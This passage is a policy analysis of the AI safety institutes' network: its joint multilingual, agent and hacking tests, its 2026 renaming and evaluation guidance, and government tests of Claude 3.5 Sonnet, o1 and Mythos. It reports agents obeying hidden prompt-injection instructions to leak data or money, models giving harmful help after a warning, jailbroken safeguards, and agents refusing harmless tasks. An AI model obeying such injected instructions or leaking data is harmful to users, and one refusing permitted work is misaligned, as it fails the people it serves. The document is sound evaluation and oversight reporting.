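Most often the model gave a warning and then harmful help, and the judge detected only the warning. In one example, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man would work for a DNA test. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage. The judge accepted this as factual, but the human marker rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test.

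The differences in the table may reflect who did the marking as well as how well the judge understands each language, because the markers changed along with the language. Each institute marked between one and three languages, most languages had few markers, and some markers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. A strict team in Tokyo and a lenient one in Paris could produce part of the difference between 18.9 and 8.3. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers. This is reassuring about the comparison of models, but it doesn't show whether the Japanese and French markers would have agreed with each other. To test that, people who speak both languages would have to mark both sets.

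Even a correct translation can change what a prompt tests. The Canadian institute wrote its Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but marked the answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but under Canadian law that copyright had expired on 1 January 2016, so there was nothing to infringe. The institute recommended that later exercises take regional law and culture into account when choosing prompts. This is sensible, but it makes the prompts less alike, so a difference in scores may come from the prompts.

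The UK led the hacking strand. It tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 hacking tasks, and on an internal benchmark of 13,000 prompts from France. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The UK ran every task and prompt ten times in Inspect, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for either benchmark. It does report that the review went faster than in the pilot. The members had reduced what Jessop calls "noise" by agreeing on prompts and software before they started, so they didn't have to reconcile three sets of logs afterwards.

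Outside the Network, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, cites the full report on the second exercise in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

### Agents, leaks and fraud

The members published the results of the third exercise alongside their meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. This time they tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a task, use tools such as e-mail or a web browser, and act without asking for permission at every step. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led another on hacking. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

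Singapore's strand used 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in each of nine languages. It added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. In the first of three groups of tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In the second, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. The agent passed if it ignored the instruction and continued with the request. The third group contained innocent requests with a hidden risk, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which included a password.

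Two agents took the test, a larger closed-weight model (A) and a smaller open-weight one (B), and two other models (C and D) served as judges. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the British institute, gives the judges' average disagreement with people. (AISI is the usual abbreviation for an AI safety or security institute.)

| | Lowest language | Highest language | Average |
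|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, tasks passed | about 33% | about 57% | about 46% |
| Agent B, tasks passed | about 14% | about 35% | about 23% |
| Judge C, disagreed with humans | 15% | 36% | about 23% |
| Judge D, disagreed with humans | 23% | 41% | about 28% |

These pass rates are much lower than the acceptability rates in the second exercise, which suggests that models are less safe as agents than in conversation. But the two exercises covered different models, tasks and risks, so the comparison is only weak evidence. With 156 tasks, the standard error is about four percentage points, so differences of a few points between languages mean very little.

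Agent A also didn't necessarily do something harmful in the other 54% of cases. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused it or couldn't operate the tools, which happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. An agent could also pass a task because it lacked skill. The Canadian markers found that agent B passed 8 percentage points more of the leakage tasks in Farsi than in English, and they suspected this was because it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

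The French institute reached a similar conclusion from its own results. In French, agent A passed 92% of the leakage tasks with a hidden instruction but only 31% of those in which the user openly asked for something harmful. A single pass rate for leakage does not show this difference, so the institute recommended a separate figure for each kind of task. It also ran the test on another model with a simpler prompt for the judge. Under the original prompt, the judge had to work out which group a task belonged to, even though the testers already knew the group.

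The judges were usually more lenient than people, except in Mandarin Chinese, where both were stricter. One agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the task as harmless. In other cases, an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People failed it for having started, while some of the judges passed it because it hadn't finished. A clearer rule could prevent disagreements over unfinished tasks, but the stolen-accounts error is harder to fix because the judges misclassified the request itself.

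People at the institutes also disagreed about, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, which determines whether an agent that does so passes or fails. Seah and colleagues recommend that institutes settle such cases before the test begins. The Canadian appendix gives agent A's English pass rate as 57.1% and the French appendix gives it as 60%, although both refer to the same test. The gap could arise if one institute left out eight of the 156 tasks as impossible to classify and the other counted them.

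Translation had become harder too, because the tools were pieces of code. The members had to decide whether to translate function names, and if they changed a person's name in a task, they had to change it in every tool that looked the person up. Some agents failed only because a translator had missed one of these changes. For Hindi, Singapore's staff replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which is more familiar in India. This made the task more realistic for Hindi speakers but slightly different from the original.

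### The benchmark mattered most

In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the European AI Office tested two open models, E and F. They used Cybench and a second benchmark, Intercode, which has 79 tasks. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text called a flag, for instance by breaking a weak code. The institutes gave it ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

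Most of the settings that Seah and colleagues expected to matter didn't. New prompts made no significant difference. When the testers took away a tool for running Python programs, the models often ran the same programs through another tool. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no more successes, although model E, which tended to repeat itself, used all its tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench. Model F tended to give up instead.

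The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. In one set of runs, model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. These differences are much larger than the 9.4-point gap on SQuAD2.0. If one institute tested model E on Intercode and another tested it on Cybench, the first would report a fairly capable hacker and the second a poor one. Model E still scored higher than model F on both benchmarks. Institutes that only want to rank models can therefore tolerate differences in method that would make a fixed threshold unreliable.

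The second big source of variation was luck. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks (57%) on some of its ten attempts but not on others, and model E did the same on 39 (49%). An institute that ran these tasks once would get a different set of successes if it ran them again. The rule on retries matters as much here as in the example of the 20% and 67% scores. If model F solved its 45 uncertain tasks half the time on average, an institute that counted any success in ten attempts would report a score about 28 percentage points higher than one that averaged the attempts. Seah and colleagues found that five attempts removed most of the uncertainty and another five made little further difference. Singapore's strand ran each model only once in each language, so luck affected its figures by an unknown amount.

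Temperature affected the two models differently, but the full report is inconsistent about which one got worse at higher temperatures. The statistical analysis and graphs show that it was model E, while the key findings and the British summary identify model F. A reader who used only the summary would tune the wrong model. The advice to try out such settings on each model before the main test holds in either case.

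Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file as encrypt.txt, but it was called encrypt.py, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. The testers also found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or a broken internet connection, in 13% of model E's cases and 40% of model F's, though a better model might have worked around them. Errors in task instructions are a problem for a network that wants comparable results, because every institute that uses the same faulty task will get the same wrong score. In the pilot, the teams found the parsing fault because their scores differed. If they had all used Singapore's parser, they might have agreed on about 90% and not investigated further.

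### Who did the work

| | Pilot, 2024 | Second exercise, February 2025 | Third exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); UK (hacking) | Singapore (leaks and fraud); UK (hacking) |
| Ran the tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with repeats in one language each by Japan and Australia; UK | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, Australia and EU |
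| Translated prompts or marked answers | – | Participating institutes, with one to three languages each to mark | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea |
| Helped analyse the hacking tests | – | Australia, EU, Japan, Singapore, US | Australia, Canada, EU, Kenya, South Korea |
| Software | Inspect, Moonshot | Moonshot; Inspect | Moonshot; Inspect |

After the pilot, a few institutes ran most of the tests and the others contributed what those institutes lacked. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and France contributed others. South Korea tried eleven temperature settings on agent A and found no significant difference in how safely it behaved. For the second exercise, Australia brought in experts from five outside research groups, including the Gradient Institute and a security company, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving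 international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

This suits institutes of very different sizes. Japan AISI's *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) puts its own staff at about 30, including part-timers, and the British institute's at about 200. A small Japanese institute can check Japanese answers better than a large foreign one can, and the institutes don't each have to run the same test. Free riding doesn't seem to have been a serious problem, perhaps because each institute was responsible for its own language and everyone would have noticed if one was missing.

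Seah and colleagues list nine of the Network's ten members as participants in the third exercise, all but the United States: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*, a short notice from July 2025, refers to ten countries, but the list of nine is more specific. The Americans had helped lead the pilot and contributed to the analysis of the hacking tests in February 2025, and American policy on AI changed during that year. The United States was still in the Network in December 2025, when its centre hosted the other members in San Diego, as NIST (2026) reports.

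The testers in the third exercise still used the American centre's version of Cybench and its accompanying agents, because the centre had made its code public. An institute can therefore help to standardise tests without attending a meeting, but the others can't count on a member that isn't taking part to repair or update the code.

### Comparability when nothing is at stake

The pilot remains the clearest comparison between institutes, and it covered only three teams and one model. Institutes can cooperate both to save effort and to check one another's results. The later exercises divided the work more efficiently, but this left fewer tests for several institutes to repeat independently. In the hacking strand of the third exercise, three institutes ran the same benchmarks, but they first aligned their set-ups and then used the combined results to compare models and settings rather than institutes.

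The teams reached agreement on GSM8K by meeting every week, noticing that one score was too low, and looking for the reason until the scores were close. They had good grounds for the correction, but teams that check for faults only when their scores differ will miss faults that bring the scores together. A stricter test would give each institute the same model and written instructions, and forbid them to talk to each other until all had submitted their scores. Laboratories in other fields compare themselves in roughly this way. The pilot teams themselves suggested registering the plan of an experiment before running it, which would be a step in this direction.

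The members also had little reason to dispute a result. In Paris they warned against reading the scores as evidence that a system was unsafe or fit for release, and in the later exercises they replaced the models' names with letters. No product was delayed because of a score, and no minister had to explain one. Technical staff discussed the SQuAD2.0 gap among themselves. If a gap that size had decided whether an American company could sell its model in Europe, lawyers and trade officials would have joined in, and the exercises don't show how the Network would cope with that.

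Access was also easy, because most of the models were open-weight. With an unreleased model, the developer might give one institute more time than another, or a version with fewer safeguards, and the scores could differ for reasons neither institute controls. The exercises also didn't cover biological or chemical weapons, where members might refuse to share the tasks. No institute had to decide whether to rely on a foreign result and cancel its own test, as institutes would need to do to reduce duplicated work on new models.

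The Network does not seem to have run a fourth joint test by late 2026. Japan AISI lists the Network's meetings up to February 2026 and mentions only three joint tests. Its staff joined a red-teaming challenge in Singapore in January 2026, where participants attacked AI systems to find weaknesses, but Singapore organised it separately. According to the AI Security Institute, when the members met in Seoul in July, they presented written guidance and planned more, particularly on agents. The guidance they had just completed does not cover testing agents, so the third joint test is still the Network's most detailed published work on how to test them.

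## The British coordinator and the common guidance of 2026

In the year between the third joint test and the Seoul guidance, the Network changed its name and its leader. Both came after a change of government in the United States, whose institute had been the Network's first chair.

### From an American chair to a British coordinator

President Trump took office two months after the Network's first meeting. The American institute did not take part in the Paris AI summit in early 2025, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). As that title suggests, the administration still planned in late May to keep "safety" in the institute's name. An early draft of the renaming announcement gave the institute largely the same duties as before, including work with other countries.

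On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. The body is now called CAISSI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

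The new centre would keep much of the testing. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for risks in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It would also assess the systems of America's adversaries, including for backdoors. Its work abroad changed more. Lutnick told it to represent American interests and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". In late 2026 NIST's website still had almost the same list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

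The centre stayed in the Network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists representatives of the United States and eight other members at the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, omitting only Kenya. MLex's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* reports that the members agreed there to keep working together on safety research even though their governments' approaches were diverging.

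In December CAISI hosted the next meeting in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. The members confirmed the Network's new name, and the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government attributed the changes to the group's "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". Apart from the old name, the British announcement doesn't contain the word "safety", and neither does Lutnick's. The news service MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

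No public document seems to show that the Americans asked for the new name. But both institutes that have led the Network had already dropped "safety" from their own names, the British one in favour of "security", so neither had much reason to defend the word "safety".

### What the coordinator can do

Very little is publicly known about the coordinator's job. The December announcement describes it as "helping shape efforts" to measure AI rigorously, and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised that the country would "lead from the front". UK AISI was more specific in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026. It described its role as "Network Coordinator in 2026" and promised to lead the writing of detailed guidance later that year.

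No government seems to have published the post's terms of reference, budget or staff numbers. There is also no public sign that the coordinator can admit a member, overrule one, or publish in the Network's name without the others' consent. The institute's phrase "in 2026" could mean a one-year term, or the institute may only have been describing its plans for that year. By early December 2026, nobody seemed to have announced a coordinator for 2027.

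Neither "coordinator" nor "chair" has a public definition, so it is unclear whether the UK has less power than the US had, although "coordinator" sounds more modest. In Sørensen and Torfing's terms, the UK's main tools are facilitation and participation. It can also influence how the Network frames its task, because whoever leads the drafting has the first chance to decide what a document covers. With about 200 staff, the British institute can write more and answer more comments than most other members.

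Frequent changes of leadership make the job harder, because a coordinator can't build much of the personal trust that Jessop considers so important with people who leave after a few months. The British institute had only an interim director, Adam Beaumont, when it became coordinator. In April 2026 the American centre hired a director and lost him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeated a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

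### One consensus, two announcements

The San Diego meeting produced a list of eight points on which the members agreed:

- Testers should decide what a test is for before they develop or run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
- They should fit the set-up to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
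- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
- They should describe each evaluation separately in their reports.
- They should make the main findings clear to readers who aren't specialists.
- They should make results robust and relevant to the real world, and state how uncertain they are.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

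It is hard to imagine an institute objecting to any of these. The list doesn't contain a rule on retries, a standard prompt, or a score at which anyone must act. The members' five open questions come closer to the matters on which they might really disagree. By July 2026 individual institutes had taken up three of them:

| Open question, February 2026 | Follow-up paper by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should a test start from a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm (a "risk model")? | – |
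| What should testers do first when they can't do everything? | France |
| Which methods and results should they share, and which should they keep secret? | Canada |
| How flexible should templates for test reports be? | – |
| How should they test whole AI systems, and not only models? | Singapore |

The British and American governments described this consensus very differently. UK AISI presents it as shared science, saying that the members "highlighted" areas of agreement and that the purpose is to build internationally recognised approaches. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), dated 13 February, is much more openly national. It credits CAISI with founding the Network and connects the centre's participation with America's AI Action Plan. It says the centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American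 values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as the discussions go on.

The claim that the American institute founded the network is partly right. The institute called the first meeting and was the first chair, but the members issued the mission statement together. Six months earlier in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU had already expressed the ambition to form such a network. The American institute also had a different name and mission at the time.

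NIST adds that the consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", citing the centre's draft on benchmark testing as an example. This is plausible, but the dates don't show who influenced whom. The members met in San Diego in early December, the centre released its draft on 30 January, and the consensus followed two weeks later. The centre may have contributed ideas at the meeting, adopted some from other members, or both.

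The British government has national aims too, and its December announcement mentions jobs, business opportunities and shaping "the global future of AI". But a coordinator has to sound acceptable to nine other members, while an American agency has to explain to its own government why it belongs to an international network. Describing the consensus as an American success may help prevent the gap Jessop warns about between delegates and the people at home. It may also make other members wonder whose science they are adopting, especially the EU, since the American centre's mission includes resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

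The American announcement is also slightly narrower than the British one, which is about evaluations in general. It is about "automated" evaluations, in which a computer or another AI model marks the answers. The members chose to write their guidance on automated evaluations.

### What the guidance owes to the American draft

The Network finished its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The document is 20 pages long, and its main text mentions the American draft, NIST AI 800-2, ten times, usually to refer readers to it for more detail.

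NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sets out voluntary practices in three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's document follows the first two parts closely. It has no equivalent of the third, though it gives some advice on error margins and finding faults. NAAIMES also takes its three principles for test design (comparability, realism and control of costs) from the American draft.

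The British contribution is strongest on elicitation. The American draft calls elicitation "performance optimisation", but the Network uses the British term and relies on the British institute's published method. For software, the Network recommends Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The government publications in the bibliography all come from the US, the UK and Singapore, the three countries that ran the pilot in 2024, except for the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

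The guidance lists 27 works in its bibliography, but none of the reports on the three joint tests. It does share some of their lessons, such as checking an AI judge against human markers. But it gives no advice on testing in several languages, although this was one of the eight points in February and the subject on which the smaller members had contributed most. It also gives little or no attention to two other points, on separate reports and on clear findings for non-specialists.

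The American text was still unfinished. NIST asked for comments until 31 March 2026 and said it didn't plan to publish them. In July the Network's guidance still cited the initial public draft. The guidance's bibliography gives 27 March as the access date for several web pages, so the drafters may have started work before the comment period closed. These dates aren't fully reliable, since one of the pages is a Singaporean document from May. If NIST changes its text in response to the comments, the Network will have to revise its guidance or leave readers with references that no longer match.

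### Strict about marking, flexible about prompts

The most useful idea in the guidance is a distinction between two kinds of comparability. Testers should always mark answers with the same criteria and graders, but how they get the answers may vary with the purpose. To learn whether a particular prompt works better on one model than on another, they should keep the prompt fixed. To learn what each model can do, they should find the prompt that suits it, because they learn little about a model's ability when it fails with a bad prompt.

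This clarifies the dispute over SQuAD2.0, the pilot's reading test, but doesn't end it. Under the new guidance, all three teams could keep their different prompts if they explained what each was for. A reader would then know that the American score, the highest, came closer to the model's best performance. But two teams looking for the best performance can still get different scores if one works harder at it, and the guidance doesn't set a minimum effort.

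NAAIMES similarly asks evaluators to choose a rule on retries that fits their purpose and to state it. The scores of 20% with one try and 67% with five would therefore both comply, and readers would know that they measure different things. If the institutes kept full logs, as NAAIMES also asks, one of them could recalculate its score using the other's rule.

More specific advice addresses a common mistake in elicitation. Testers who try thirty prompts on the same questions and report the best score are partly reporting luck. They should instead use two to five of the benchmark's questions to explore how the model behaves, 70 to 80% to improve the prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30% only once, for the final score.

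This protection makes scores less precise when a benchmark is small. Suppose a benchmark has a hundred programs and a model can find the flaw in half of them. A score on all hundred has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, while a score on 20 to 30 has a standard error of 9 to 11 points. If a benchmark doesn't come already divided, NAAIMES tells evaluators to divide it themselves and document how they did it. Two institutes could then follow the guidance, hold back different programs, and report scores ten points apart for a model that behaved identically in both places. The drafters call the percentages a rule of thumb and note that the absolute number of questions matters more. The Network could remove this source of disagreement by publishing one division of each common benchmark for all members to use.

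Another piece of advice could hide errors. To find out whether a provider is running a damaged version of a model, evaluators should check that their early results roughly match the developer's scores or other published ones, and investigate large differences. This will catch many faults, but a team that investigates only surprising results will tend to end up near the developer's number, even when the developer is wrong. Registering test plans in advance would help. The pilot teams suggested this in 2024, but the guidance calls it best practice only in the glossary, not in the steps evaluators should follow.

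### Who should use it

NAAIMES wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators, especially new ones that will run existing benchmarks before they build their own. The network reasons that businesses and governments need competent testers to help them decide how to adopt AI. The institutes don't promise to follow the advice themselves.

Addressing evaluators resembles what Abbott and Snidal call orchestration, but so far the Network has only given them advice. An orchestrator usually also offers money, training or public recognition, and the Network has no budget for the first two. Recognition would cost less, but the members would have to agree on who deserves it, and an evaluator they left out might accuse them of favouring a competitor.

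The document doesn't ask evaluators to sign up or to report how they use it, so the Network has no simple way to find out whether anyone follows it. Private evaluators also have a reason to please their clients. An evaluator could choose a weak prompt to make a dangerous ability look small, describe the prompt honestly, and still comply with much of the guidance. The client could then advertise the score without the description.

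### What it leaves out

The scope is narrow. The guidance doesn't cover:

- agents;
- red-teaming;
- propensities, or what a model tends to do as distinct from what it can do;
- human uplift, the extent to which AI helps people carry out a task better than they could with, for example, an internet search;
- tests of professional-level work that need an expert's judgement;
- "open-world" evaluations, a newer kind of test;
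- how to build a new evaluation;
- how to interpret the results.

The drafters say that automated tests will probably be among the first that new evaluators run, and that the Network may cover other kinds later. This is a fair reason to start with automated tests, but they suit the AI of 2023 better than that of 2026, when developers sell agents that browse the web, write software and spend their users' money. The members knew agents were important, because they had tested them together a year earlier. The American draft covers agents, and in March Princeton researchers asked NIST to consider their findings on how reliable agents are (*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). NAAIMES refers readers who want advice on agents to the American draft and to outside publications.

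The guidance does not cover how to interpret test results, an omission that affects governments most. The Network's 2024 mission statement had listed shared approaches to interpretation among its four areas of work. An evaluator can follow every step of the guidance and report that a model scored 73.3, but will find no advice on whether that score is a cause for concern. Members are also most likely to disagree about interpretation, since a regulator may have to act on a score that an agency with a mission to resist foreign regulation would rather treat as information.

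The US has since moved first on uplift, another missing subject. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft, which was released on 24 November 2026 and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. If the Network follows the pattern of 2026, its own guidance on uplift will start from this draft.

The draft also shows that the American centre still publishes advice on how to test, which qualifies the Associated Press report that it has stopped publishing its research. According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August why the centre no longer published its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Without those reports, other members of the Network can adopt the American method but can't compare their results with American ones, so they may not find out if the same instructions lead to different scores.

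American agencies are now supposed to write "SI", for "superintelligence", where the rest of the Network writes "AI". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some of them still use the old term. Many researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect far beyond human ability, so a foreign evaluator who reads the new draft could misunderstand what it covers.

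### The Seoul meeting and the papers that followed

The members completed the guidance in time for their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, held alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. Companies and civil society organisations also took part in the meeting. According to Britain's AI Security Institute, the members showed one another their tools, including the institute's new engineering manual, and discussed the difficulties of testing agents. The institute expects the next guidance to focus particularly on what agents can do.

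Three institutes also published papers on the questions left open in February, under their own names rather than as a consensus. The Canadian institute argues for openness, with exceptions for dangerous material. The French institute advises testers with little time or money to start from the decision their work will inform. It recommends asking who will make that decision and which results would change it, then running a light test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. This advice partly fills the gap on interpretation, since testers who know which results would change a decision have already begun to interpret their scores.

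Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) notes that people usually use a model as part of a product that also includes filters, company data and tools. A model that might invent a historical fact on its own could, in a customer-service chatbot, invent a refund policy or send a refund to the wrong person. Singapore AISI recommends testing the whole product under realistic conditions, with the tools and memory that real users would have. Where no general pass mark exists, testers can name some failures they will not accept and compare the rest with an earlier version of the product or with human performance.

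This is good advice for a bank that wants to test its chatbot, but it makes results harder to compare. The more closely a test fits one product, the less its score reveals about another, and Singapore AISI lists this among the unsolved problems. The guidance recommends marking every model by the same criteria, while the Singaporean paper recommends choosing criteria that suit the product. Both can be right, because a government comparing ten models has a different purpose from a company about to release one chatbot. The Network hasn't yet explained how to connect the two kinds of result.

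### A talking shop with a publication

In one respect, the Network did better than Jessop's talking shop, which would probably have produced another list of principles. In February the British institute promised detailed guidance within the year, and the members finished it by July. By then, three of them had also written papers on the open questions.

But the guidance tells other people how to test. If the members have changed their own practice, their reports from now on should state their rules on retries, how they divided their benchmarks, and whether they measured best or ordinary performance. It is too early to judge after a few months, and one of the most important cases can't be checked because the American centre has not disclosed its results.

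The UK's double role as coordinator and member has caused no visible quarrel. The guidance promotes British software and elicitation methods, but it also promotes Singapore's software and takes its framework from the US. The Belgian transport department, by contrast, lost its partners' trust partly by drafting a plan they considered paternalistic. The British task was much easier, since the guidance lets every institute keep its own prompts and takes no money or powers from anyone. It would be harder if a British score contradicted another member's, because the UK would then be a party to the dispute it was supposed to help resolve, and the Network has no one else to help resolve it.

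Despite being coordinator, the British institute lost access to new models for 17 days in September 2026 because of a request from another member's government.

The guidance is voluntary, and much of it consists of questions that testers should answer for themselves, which seems to reduce the danger of settling on one best practice too early. An institute that finds a better method can use it immediately. Dependence on a single source is more worrying. If the American draft overlooks a fault and the Network repeats its advice, evaluators in many countries may overlook the same fault, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Jessop's remedy is to keep some methods in reserve, which the Network could do by asking one or two institutes to test the same models with a different method.

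### Did the narrow remit keep the Americans in?

Defenders of the Network can reply that it had to stay narrow to keep the United States as a member. Discussing prompts and error margins threatens nobody, whereas an administration hostile to foreign regulation might well have left a group that discussed which models were too dangerous to sell.

Several facts support this. The US didn't take part in the third joint test, in 2025, but it hosted the meeting at which the Network took its new name, and its draft became the basis for the first guidance. NIST also justifies American participation by the science of measurement, a subject the Network had just added to its name. American membership is valuable to the other members too, because the American and British institutes have written a joint paper on analysing test logs, which the guidance recommends, and many of the leading developers are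 American.

The order of events gives less support to the idea that a narrower remit kept the US in the Network. The US sent a representative to Vancouver in July 2025, when the Network still had "safety" in its name and was publishing a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content. A month earlier, Lutnick had told the centre to represent American interests abroad, and in late May the administration had considered keeping "safety" in the name of its own institute. So the old remit hadn't driven the Americans out, at least in the first six months of the new administration. They also had a reason to stay whatever the remit, because a government that wants to dominate international standards needs to be present where others discuss them.

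The narrow remit probably made the Americans more active, though it may not have been necessary to keep them as members. Nobody outside the negotiations can know what would have happened if the other members had insisted on the old name. Models were withheld from British testers nine months after the renaming, so the technical remit didn't stop the US government from obstructing the Network's coordinator, even though the US remained a member.

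## Several governments testing the same model

Developers choose who can test their unreleased commercial models, unlike the mostly open-weight models used in the Network's joint exercises. The American and British institutes first tested such unreleased models together in late 2024, each under its own agreements with the developers. Such agreements still largely determine which governments can test a new model.

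### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The British and American governments agreed in April 2024 to develop safety tests together, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that year, before the American institute had an agreement with the company. The American agreements of August 2024 covered major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI both before and after release, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2024).

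The first model the US and UK institutes tested together was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that each institute ran its own tests during a limited period of access. Staff first tried a small set of tasks, read the results by hand, and fixed prompts and software that were holding the model back. Then they ran the full tests and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. The two institutes next tested OpenAI's o1, which came out in December.

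The institutes compared each new model with several existing ones. The table combines the scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Scores are percentages, with the best existing model's score in brackets.

| Test | New Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking tasks | 32.5 (35) | 45 (35) |
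| UK: "apprentice"-level hacking tasks | 36 (29) | 36 (46) |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57 (48) | 48 (49) |
| UK: software engineering | 66 (64) | 50 (67) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47 (35) | 57 (58) |

The American and British hacking tests gave opposite results for both models. The new Sonnet did slightly worse than the best existing model on the American test and better on the British one, and the reverse was true of o1.

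This is the closest two institutes have come to publicly disagreeing about the same model, and the difference is small. On 40 tasks, 2.5 points is one task. o1's lead is four tasks and came largely from cryptography problems. The British set had 47 tasks, 32 of them private, so the institutes weren't measuring quite the same thing. NIST also warns that smaller differences may fall within the margins of error.

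The British results also contain a less obvious discrepancy. The December tests compared o1 with the same four models as the October comparison, including the new Sonnet. The best of the four scored 36% on the apprentice-level tasks in October and 46% in December, on a set of tasks that the British institute described in the same words. The American figure for the best of the four stayed at 35%. The published summaries give no reason for the British rise. The testers had reworked their software to cope with faults in the way o1 used tools, and this may have helped the older models too. The ten-point rise, in about a month, was as large as the gap between o1 and its best rival in either country.

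Both institutes tested the new Sonnet's safeguards by trying to trick it into answering harmful requests, and both usually succeeded. The American institute used public methods, while the British one used a mixture of public and private methods. Because the methods were partly different, the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone.

The institutes' biology results could not be compared, because the American institute published its results for both models while the British one said only that it was not publishing its findings "at this time".

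### Who could test Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but limited access to selected organisations, because the model had found thousands of security holes in software. The British institute was one of the few public bodies outside the United States that could test it.

The AI Security Institute published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also gave it "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial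 equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems there, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial ones. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the institute said it couldn't be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of the Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts, luck could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, though no model had finished Cooling Tower before. A second government that started testing in May would have tested a different model under the same name, and its results might have seemed to contradict the British result from April.

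In April, The Decoder reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was talking to Anthropic but couldn't test Mythos directly, and that the European Commission wouldn't say whether its AI Office had access. OpenAI gave the Commission access to one of its own new models, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. The Commission said it would obtain Mythos, if it needed to, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

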